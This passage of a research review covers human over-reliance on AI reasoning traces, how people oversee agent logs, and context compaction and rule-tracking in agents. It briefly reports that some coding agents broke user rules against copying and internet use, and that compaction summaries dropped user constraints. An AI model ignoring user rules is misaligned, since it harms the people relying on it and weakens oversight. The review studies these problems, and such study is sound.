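|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0 | 81.3 | 16.2 |
| Extensive | 90.7 | 81.7 | 15.0 |

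All three groups agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had information the AI lacked. But agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning and by only about 9 points in the two groups that saw reasoning. Both of those groups also gained significantly less accuracy from the extra information. Three lines of argument were no more persuasive than one, so shortening the text would probably not solve the problem.

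The effects are modest. Over 20 candidates, a four-percentage-point increase in agreement is less than one extra decision per person, and the loss in accuracy is about half a decision. Chen and colleagues also refer to the agreement they measured as "trust".

The gain is accuracy in the second phase minus accuracy in the first. Reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, where following the AI was a good policy, so part of the smaller gain comes from a better start. The smaller gain therefore does not prove that reasoning made the later decisions worse. The agreement figures are stronger evidence of over-reliance, since participants who saw reasoning kept following the AI's advice when they had the most reason to reject it.

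One possible explanation is that the reasoning seemed complete. It compared education with experience and reached a conclusion without mentioning the factor that mattered most. The participants were ordinary people working on an artificial task, and Chen and colleagues note that experts could be more or less easily swayed.

### When the reader cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the opposite situation, in which readers know too little to check the AI's answer. They showed high school graduates an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Kambhampati also worked on the ALFWorld critique of ReAct.

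Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had produced the answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written afterwards by a different model.

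| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accepted answers that were wrong (%) | Judgments that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 57.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

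People who saw the trace accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. Both groups accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures. In it, traces raise acceptance of correct answers from 60.9% to 76.0% and accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. It doesn't list the share of wrong answers accepted, but its other columns imply one. Precision, p, is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall, r, is the share of correct answers that people accepted. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers,

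a₀ = r(1 − p) / p

When people saw traces, precision was 0.579 and recall was 0.760, which implies that they accepted about 55% of wrong answers. When they saw the answer alone, precision was 0.533 and recall was 0.609, which implies about 53%. In either table, traces changed the acceptance of wrong answers by less than two percentage points.

False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with traces. This does not support the claim in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust. In a footnote, they acknowledge that people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, and attribute this to those people's limited knowledge of the subjects. The claim fits the group shown the one-sided argument a little better, because they accepted slightly more wrong answers, but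 their false trust was also lower than with the answer alone.

The results do not firmly establish that traces help. The paper's regressions compare every group with the one that saw arguments on both sides, so none compares traces with the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats all judgments as independent suggests that chance would produce an accuracy gap this large about one time in seven, and an increase this large in acceptance of correct answers about 3% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because each person made eight judgments.

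How much a reader gains from examining each answer also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, so that people could not do well by accepting everything. If nine answers in ten had been correct, someone who accepted everything would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group in the experiment. Examining each answer from a model that accurate gains a reader little, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

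#### Feeling that one understands

Participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, the lowest figure of any group, and for 83.0% of the arguments in favour of the answer. A different model wrote those arguments after the answer existed, so they couldn't describe how the first model had reached it.

Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged a smaller share correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Their sense of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right. They may, however, have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

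### Arguments on both sides

The researchers asked the model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. They compare this to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them.

People who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of the five groups. In the regressions, they accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favour (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than people who saw traces (p = 0.139) or only the answer (p = 0.156). They were also 7.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the answer. This difference was significant in the regressions (p = 0.032), but it is uncertain because a simpler interval in the same appendix runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points.

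Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures for traces suggest otherwise. Compared with traces, arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of correct answers by 7.3 points and of wrong answers by 7.1, and accuracy was the same. People became more cautious but no better at judging answers. That caution could still be useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, such as when an agent is about to delete files.

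The example in the appendix shows why the case against an answer may make readers doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. The AI had solved an integral correctly, so the case against its answer could only list mistakes someone might have made, such as getting −1 for a term that equals 1. A reader who can't do the calculation has no way to tell such a list from a real objection.

### Do readers notice errors in the reasoning?

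Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning and asked people whether they saw any. In the paper's revised version, 800 participants each judged one case. A case consisted of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

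| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Stated trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but only 39.4% of the omissions. Some of the reported omissions were probably guesses, since 15.5% of readers also reported an error where the researchers had planted none. These rates may be higher than in everyday reading, because the researchers asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

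Park and colleagues found that people who reported more trust tended to report fewer errors, which they see as a sign that trust no longer depended on scrutiny. But the same pattern would appear if people lowered their trust after finding an error, as they should. Readers who noticed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. The more worrying result is that those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

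When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "it is evident that" to the reasoning, the share of readers who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, while stated trust stayed at 2.70. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the fall could be fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for omissions.

Omissions were also the most common error when six models reasoned about similar cases without planted mistakes, affecting roughly 56–68% of their reasoning. Some omissions are minor, since a writer may skip an obvious step, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have seen the planted omissions this way.

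Asking another model to check the reasoning is of limited help. Six models found only 30–68% of the planted omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% in one test, but the model then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

### From answers to agents

Palod's participants had no tool results to check the reasoning against, unlike readers of a ReAct trajectory. Palod and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim. Observations probably have similar effects, helping people who read them but making a bad answer look well researched to people who don't.

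Observations make a misreading easier to spot than a missing check. The misread date in the Tarn Library run contradicts the article, so anyone who compares the two lines can see the error. If the agent in the Velm Bridge run had answered without confirming its guess about the designer, every line in the record could still have been true, and Park's results suggest that most readers would not have noticed the missing check.

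*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking what a group of cooperating agents had done. The existing display listed and summarised the agents' steps, but participants using it missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long records. Summarising several steps together shortened the record but could hide mistakes in how the agents had carried them out.

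The researchers then built an interface that organised the record around the task's requirements and the agents' assumptions. It took a long time to learn, and it increased participants' confidence, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also reports, in its overview of the field, that confidence improved more than accuracy. Many participants had a browser and did the task themselves, which is a sound check but defeats the purpose of using an agent.

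Better displays can help people understand what an agent did. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares a visual display of a coding agent's run with the agent's ordinary log. Participants answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded runs, on what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. The researchers report that people answered more accurately and faster with the visual display. But the participants knew their task was to study the runs, as developers do when they use debugging tools. The experiment doesn't show whether people who only want a result would look at the display, or would reject a faulty result.

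*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) examined risk and user control in an experiment where 248 people used agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a complete plan, then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved in the execution where necessary. But users easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible.

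A complete plan is closer to the front-loaded thoughts in the ALFWorld tests than to ReAct's alternating steps. Alternating steps give a supervisor much more to read but also more chances to intervene, since each new observation may show that the plan was wrong.

These agent studies vary the display or the user's involvement, so they don't isolate the effect of the thoughts. A direct test would show two groups the same successful and failed runs, with the same actions and observations, but include the thoughts for only one group. It would then compare the shares of good and bad results that each group accepted. If the thoughts raised both shares equally, they would make people more likely to accept a result without helping them tell good results from bad ones.

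People may also read much less in practice than in an experiment. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. It cites another study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

The same overview describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them. The rules about what such agents may do and when they must ask permission may therefore matter more than how much reasoning they show when they ask.

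## How can an agent forget when its context is sent again at every step?

Sending an agent's full history again at every step discards nothing. The agent loses information when the controller leaves something out of the context, cuts the oldest steps or replaces them with a poor summary. The model can also fail to use a fact that is still in its context. A 2026 test used 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts. When another model compressed the agents' history partway through to about a tenth of its length, they finished 56.7% of the tasks on average.

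### What carries over from one call to the next

Each model call is stateless, so the next prompt has to include anything that the next call needs from this one. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the program around the model adds earlier output to each new prompt, out of the user's sight.

When a provider's server stores the conversation, the developer can send only the newest message, but the server still has to put the earlier ones into the model's context, where they take up just as many tokens.

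In a ReAct loop, the transcript is the agent's memory (Afoud and Wu, 2026, *VReAct*). Because it includes every failed attempt, most of what the model reads late in a task is about steps it has already finished or got wrong.

The word "stateless" often confuses this point, because an agent called stateless can still receive its complete history. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) compared a "stateless" agent with a "stateful" one across 40 rounds of speeding up a piece of code. At each round, the "stateless" agent received every earlier version of the code with its timing, while the "stateful" agent received only a summary with the last five results, the best code so far and at most 20 recent messages.

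Both agents made stateless calls to the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and did about equally well, making the code 1.87 and 1.91 times as fast. The main difference was in input tokens. The agent with the full history used 1,245,477, and the one with the shortened history used 600,161. Jabbarvaziri writes that the second design can run indefinitely without truncation or summarization, but it uses fewer tokens because it truncates and summarizes the history.

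*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026), an early draft of a position paper, also calls ReAct-style agents stateless, in the sense that they can't carry what they learn from one task to the next. That is true of Yao's original agent, which began every question with the same prompt, but it doesn't explain forgetting within a task.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) states the correct version: the full history is sufficient because the agent intentionally discards nothing, but the model has to find what matters in an ever longer text. An agent can therefore miss a fact in four ways:

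- The controller never adds the fact to the context, for example because it shortens a long search result first.
- The controller drops the step that contained the fact.
- A summary replaces the step and omits or distorts the fact.
- The context contains the fact, but the model doesn't use it.

A better model might use a fact that a weaker one overlooked, but not if the controller has removed that fact from the context and the model can't look it up again.

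### How fast the history grows

Suppose an agent's prompt has 2,000 tokens, each step adds 1,500, and the model's context window holds 32,000. Let p be the length of the prompt and s the length of a step. The call at step t then contains

cₜ = p + (t − 1)s = 2,000 + 1,500(t − 1)

tokens. This comes to exactly 32,000 at step 21 and 33,500 at step 22. If the controller makes room by dropping the oldest step, the call at step 22 contains the prompt and steps 2 to 21. The model no longer receives what the agent learned at step 1, unless a later step repeated it. By step 40, the call contains only steps 20 to 39. In practice the limit usually comes a little sooner, because the model's reply also needs room in the window.

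Each call is longer than the last by the same amount, so the cost per step grows linearly. The total over n steps is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = np + s·n(n − 1)/2

which grows with the square of n. For 40 steps with nothing dropped, it is 80,000 + 1,170,000 = 1,250,000 input tokens, almost the same as Jabbarvaziri measured for the full history. Doubling the run to 80 steps would nearly quadruple the total, to 4.9 million.

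| Step | Tokens in this call, full history | Total sent so far | Tokens in this call, oldest steps dropped | Total sent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 15,500 | 87,500 | 15,500 | 87,500 |
| 21 | 32,000 | 357,000 | 32,000 | 357,000 |
| 22 | 33,500 | 390,500 | 32,000 | 389,000 |
| 40 | 60,500 | 1,250,000 | 32,000 | 965,000 |

The full-history columns assume a larger window, since the last call needs at least 60,500 tokens. Several current models have windows of about a million tokens, enough for this agent to reach step 666. But some agents now work for hours on one task and produce several hundred thousand tokens, and a single step can add far more than 1,500 tokens.

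#### Why caching doesn't help the agent remember

Most of the 1.25 million tokens are repeats. The last call contains 60,500 tokens, of which 59,000 were already in the call before it. For each token, a transformer computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can therefore store these values and reuse them when a new prompt starts with exactly the same text, so the model processes only the new part. With this cache, the model would compute these values for only 60,500 tokens across all 40 calls.

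Cached text still takes up room in the context window because the model uses it to compute each new token. Caching therefore saves computation but doesn't let the model use a longer history. The model also can't use the cache to recover a step that the controller has dropped from the prompt.

Dropping old steps can undo the savings. From step 22 onwards, removing the oldest step changes the text right after the 2,000-token prompt, so the model must reprocess the other 30,000 tokens at every call. Over 40 steps, it would process 602,000 uncached tokens, about ten times as many as with the full history. A controller that uses a cache therefore causes less reprocessing if it removes many steps at once.

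### How current agents shorten their history

Most coding agents now rely on compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the controller starts a new context from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode as examples, and reports that most agents compact when the context reaches 90–95% of the window. *Slipstream* (2026) instead reports that agent systems compact well before the window is full, because models work less reliably with long contexts.

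Agents also differ in what they keep word for word. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the new context contains the summary and the last few steps, so the agent still has the exact current state of its environment.

Another method removes old tool results and leaves the rest. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the controller keeps each tool's name and inputs but replaces each old result with a note that it has been cleared. It keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and clears older ones only if that frees at least 20,000 tokens. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes "discard-all", a more drastic method for search agents. Once the context passes a threshold, the controller removes every past thought, action and observation and starts again from the question and a minimal description of the task.

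Providers offer some of these functions on their own servers. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic's interface can summarise the history and clear old tool results and thinking blocks. Anthropic says clearing tool results alone improved search agents' performance on an internal test by 29%.

Removing old results can help because search agents collect a lot of text that they never need again. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports that training a search agent worked less well without a limit on old tool results. With the limit, the agent made substantially more tool calls, and its longest contexts shrank by about three quarters.

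### What summaries leave out

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can continue from a summary. They collected successful runs on 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. They stopped each run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, and one of 12 recent models compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with the task instruction intact and its files or other surroundings unchanged.

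The agents finished 68.5% of the tasks with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, and 46.0% with summaries from Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, the worst. Search and coding showed opposite patterns. The last column gives the results when the coding agent continued with neither the history nor a summary.

| Point of compression | Search, with summary (%) | Coding, with summary (%) | Coding, no history or summary (%) |
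|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

A coding agent's progress is largely in the files it has changed, so it can recover much of what it did by reading them. At the earliest point, the summary did not help. A search agent's findings exist only in its context, and the longer it has searched, the more a summary can leave out.

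The test was harsher than ordinary use. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when the researchers compressed them, so the summaries had a few hundred tokens at most, although any current context window could have held the full histories. The agent could also take only as many further steps as the original run had needed. The main results don't include a score for continuing with the full history under the same step limit, so the limit may have caused some of the failures.

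Chen and colleagues also examined the summaries the agent relied on in failed runs. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs where the agent gave up or answered too early (56.7%) than in runs where it ran out of steps (46.0%).

A summary can also add things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that after compaction an agent can't tell a plan the summarising model made up from a fact the agent observed. In ReAct's terms, the labels that separated thoughts from observations are gone. The researchers surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most ask for decisions and next steps, which encourages the summarising model to make up such plans.

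#### Lost rules

Salle and colleagues tested whether summaries keep the user's rules. They had agents rebuild two existing programs from scratch under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the first message, and the summary replaced that message along with everything else. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

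On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. But part of the rise may be due to which models wrote the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, and they left out 2.73 and 1.76 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

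The researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed left out 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model used as a judge. They left out only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

These losses may not show up in an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether their context was compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers when compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so it could easily miss a small effect. The agents could also recover most of what they needed in these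 tasks from files, whereas the rules existed only in the context.

Some agents broke the rules about copying and internet use, but they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules in compaction can't explain why they started. A controller can prevent this loss by keeping the original instructions word for word, as the one in *CompAct-Bench* did. It would also have to keep any instructions the user adds later.

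Saving the full history in a file is not enough by itself. Salle and colleagues tried this and told the agent in each summary where the file was, but the results did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agent has to realise that information is missing, open the file and find that information before the model can use it.

### When the fact is there but the model doesn't use it

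A model may not use its history well even when that history is complete. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting the facts of a short problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. They separately asked the model to repeat the facts and the question exactly, to check that it could still find them.

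With 30,000 tokens of essays in its context, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the essays. Larger models held up better when the researchers used blank space instead of essays. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on exam questions, and made no mistakes adding up variables. The paper's figures for Claude are identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. All the models tested are now old.

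Du and colleagues then hid the filler completely from the smaller models but kept the facts and the question as far apart as before. Accuracy still fell by 7.9 to 50 points at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for simple retrieval. Liu put a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked five small models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler (random words, numbers or repeated sentences), a model with 1.5 billion parameters still answered 96–99% of the questions correctly. When Liu hid the same filler as Du and colleagues had, accuracy fell to about 50%. Hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbering that doesn't occur in training, so length alone doesn't explain the loss in that test.

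Liu argues that the real problem is text that competes with the fact. A transformer divides its attention among the tokens in its context. If the fact has the attention score s* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the share that goes to the fact is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores add little to the sum, but a few near-copies of the fact can take much of its share. Across about 126,000 trials, this share explained 35–58% of the variation in how much the models' probability for the right answer fell, while length explained 2–8%.

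When Liu filled the context with similar sentences about codes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But these contexts also contained sentences that gave the river a different code, and nothing showed which code was correct, so no reader could have answered reliably. In shorter contexts without such contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, even with many similar sentences.

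Agents' histories contain contradictions of this kind, such as a file before and after an edit. The model has to use their order to tell which version is current. Du's results on mathematics and coding also remain relevant, because reasoning with a fact is harder than finding it. Liu agrees that length may harm reasoning, and found that adding blank space lowered one model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%.

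Evidence from agents is less controlled. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The relevant information was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, as ReAct did in some of its failed HotpotQA runs. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no worse in Salle's experiment when their contexts could grow to 380,000 tokens, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the task.

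### Why a full log can mislead

A controller can keep every step in its log and still send the model only some of them. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, makes this separation explicit. It keeps an exact record of the steps z₀, …, zₜ and applies a rule C to decide what the model sees next:

oₜ₊₁ = C(z₀, z₁, …, zₜ)

In the original ReAct code, C returned the full history. When an agent trims or compacts its history, the log and the context differ, and only the context can affect the model's next action.

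Suppose the agent from the token example reads at step 1 that the Tarn Library opened in 1955, but at step 22 it names the mayor for 1952. The call at step 22 began with step 2, so it did not include the year. Someone reading the full log would see the correct year and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. A diagnostic tool that uses only the trajectory could make the same mistake. Keeping step 1 in the context might fix the error, but rewording the prompt or switching to a stronger model probably would not.

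*T1* (2026) describes a case from the training of agents that work in a command line. The context budget did not match the summary length that the controller requested, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The controller then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs hit their time limit. Training otherwise appeared normal. Longer runs can also mean useful extra work, so the researchers recommend checking what history the agent retains after each compaction before changing the training reward.

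The log must therefore include the exact context of every call, with the instructions, any summary and the tool results as the model received them. At roughly four characters per token, all 40 contexts in the example would take up only about 5 megabytes. If the provider trims the history on its own server, the developer's copy of the messages may contain results that the model did not receive, so the log should also record what the provider removed.

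A developer who has the exact context can first check whether it included the fact. If the fact was missing, the developer can add it, run the same call several times and see whether the action changes. If the fact was there, the developer can remove competing or outdated text and try again.

Searching the context for an exact phrase can miss information that the agent has restated in other words. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested agents after deleting a preference that the user had withdrawn. The agents' summaries had already paraphrased the preference, and in 80% of episodes the agents still acted on it without repeating the deleted text.

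## Does keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt help the agent remember?

Keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt helps some agents and barely affects others, and it doesn't replace thinking again before each action. In an experiment from October 2026, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move a file when it did not reason, and in 1.9% when it reasoned before each command. When it also kept its earlier thoughts, the rate was 1.4%, but that further drop could be due to chance. Earlier thoughts mattered more on questions that take several searches, where removing them lowered four models' accuracy by 9 to 23 percentage points.

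### What current interfaces keep

Yao's original code sent every earlier thought back to the model. Current chat interfaces may remove some of them, usually based on which turn they came from. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's answer, so it can include many tool calls.

Within the current turn, the main interfaces keep the thoughts. Anthropic counts a whole tool-use loop as one turn, so its rule about returning thinking blocks covers every step of the loop. The defaults for earlier turns differ between models, as Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues report in *Think or Remember* (2026):

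| Models | Thoughts from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Removed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Kept, and billed as input |
| OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 | Removed |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept |
| Qwen3.6 | Removed, unless the developer switches retention on |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends keeping thoughts from all turns while the task's goals, assumptions and priorities are stable, and only those from the current turn when earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. DeepSeek instead advises developers to discard earlier reasoning, according to *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026).

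When developers manage the history themselves, OpenAI sends them the reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back still encrypted. Their log of a call's exact context therefore includes text they can't read, even though it can affect the next action.

The chat templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which turn a conversation into the text the model receives, remove reasoning from earlier turns by default. If the controller sends each observation as a user message, every step starts a new turn, and the model never sees its earlier thoughts. The same rule can keep all of a run's thoughts if the controller keeps the whole run in one turn.

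### A task with changing locks

In ReAct, the agent writes a thought before acting and keeps it in the prompt for later steps. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi test these two practices separately. Their agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, and issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

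The first observation lists which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked. An episode might go like this for two of the files, if the agent hasn't moved either one:

| Time | What the agent reads | alpha.log is now | beta.log is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | alpha.log: unlocked, beta.log: locked | unlocked | locked |
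| After command 2 | beta.log toggled | unlocked | unlocked |
| After command 4 | alpha.log toggled | locked | unlocked |
| After command 6 | beta.log toggled | locked | locked |

The agent has to work out the last two columns itself. Let ℓ₀ be 1 if the history last gave a file as locked and 0 if it gave it as unlocked, and let k be the number of toggles since then. The current value is

ℓ = (ℓ₀ + k) mod 2

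The final value for beta.log is (1 + 2) mod 2 = 1, so the file is locked again. If the agent wrote after its second command that beta.log was unlocked, that note is now out of date.

Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often the agent broke the rule:

violation rate = attempts on locked files / all attempts

An attempt is a command to move or delete a file that has not yet reached the archive. The system refuses the command if the file is locked, but the attempt still counts as a violation.

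Every condition kept all observations and commands in the prompt. In one condition, the model wrote only commands. In the other three, it also wrote a thought at each step, and these conditions differed in which parts of its earlier output the controller kept. One of these three, the default in the Qwen templates, kept the short reply after each thought but not the thought itself.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns (%) | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns (%) |
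|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning, commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning, commands and replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B in the shorter episodes, generating thoughts lowered the violation rate from 22.8% to 1.9%. Keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt lowered it to 1.4%, but the interval for that 0.5-point difference includes zero. The agent made 14 violations in 737 attempts without its earlier thoughts and 10 in 696 with them.

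Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 44% of episodes without reasoning and in about 75% with it, regardless of what the controller kept in the prompt. The agent therefore did not avoid violations by doing less of the task.

Most of the violations without reasoning had little to do with tracking changes. Of the 112 that Qwen3-8B committed on log files, 106 involved a file whose last stated value was "locked". The agent had this value in plain text, and it was still current.

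#### Where retention did help

In episodes of sixteen turns with seven toggles, keeping all thoughts lowered the violation rate by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.1. Keeping only the replies did not lower it. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which feature of the longer episodes made earlier thoughts more useful.

Keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt also helped Qwen3.5-9B in ways that the violation rate doesn't measure. The agent completed 65% of the shorter tasks with its earlier thoughts and 53% without them. In episodes where the report was unlocked at some point, the agent ended with it locked 13.8 percentage points more often when it had its earlier thoughts. This looks like remembering a goal, but the goal also appeared in every prompt, and the researchers did not check what the thoughts said about it.

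Retained thoughts saved some writing too. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its earlier thoughts and about 3,600 with them.

In a plain-text prompt that alternates observations with the agent's text, as the original ReAct prompt did, keeping earlier thoughts had a much larger effect. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 17.7% when the history showed only commands and 7.6% when it also showed the thoughts. This seems to be mainly because the model copied the pattern of its history. It wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns when the history contained no thoughts, compared with 13% when the history included them. The older models in the ALFWorld tests likewise wrote thoughts only if their examples contained them. In such prompts, earlier thoughts may help mainly by leading the model to keep thinking.

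### When a note goes out of date

A thought records what the agent believed at the time, so a later event can make it wrong. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They continued each history both with and without a new announcement that the file's lock had been toggled. The notes were the short replies, and they removed the longer thoughts from every version.

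The table shows in how many of the 75 cases Qwen3-8B then moved the file. After the toggle, every move breaks the rule.

| Condition | No new toggle | After the toggle locked the file |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 |

Without current reasoning, the agent moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes and 10 without them. When it had no notes, it moved the file just as rarely before the lock, so the lower number doesn't mean that it noticed the change. The notes made the agent willing to move the file, and the later announcement of the lock hardly affected that.

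Another 75 histories tested the reverse, with a note that the file was locked and a toggle that unlocked it. The researchers combined both sets into one score, the average change in the right direction. A correct response means fewer moves after a file is locked and more after it is unlocked. With notes and no reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored

((36 − 31) + (9 − 3)) / 150 = 0.07

and with notes and reasoning it scored

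((52 − 21) + (19 − 0)) / 150 = 0.33

Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 when it reasoned with its notes. With reasoning but no notes, the score was 0.19, so the notes helped an agent that also thought about the new event. After a locking toggle, the model moved the file in one case and checked its status in 36.

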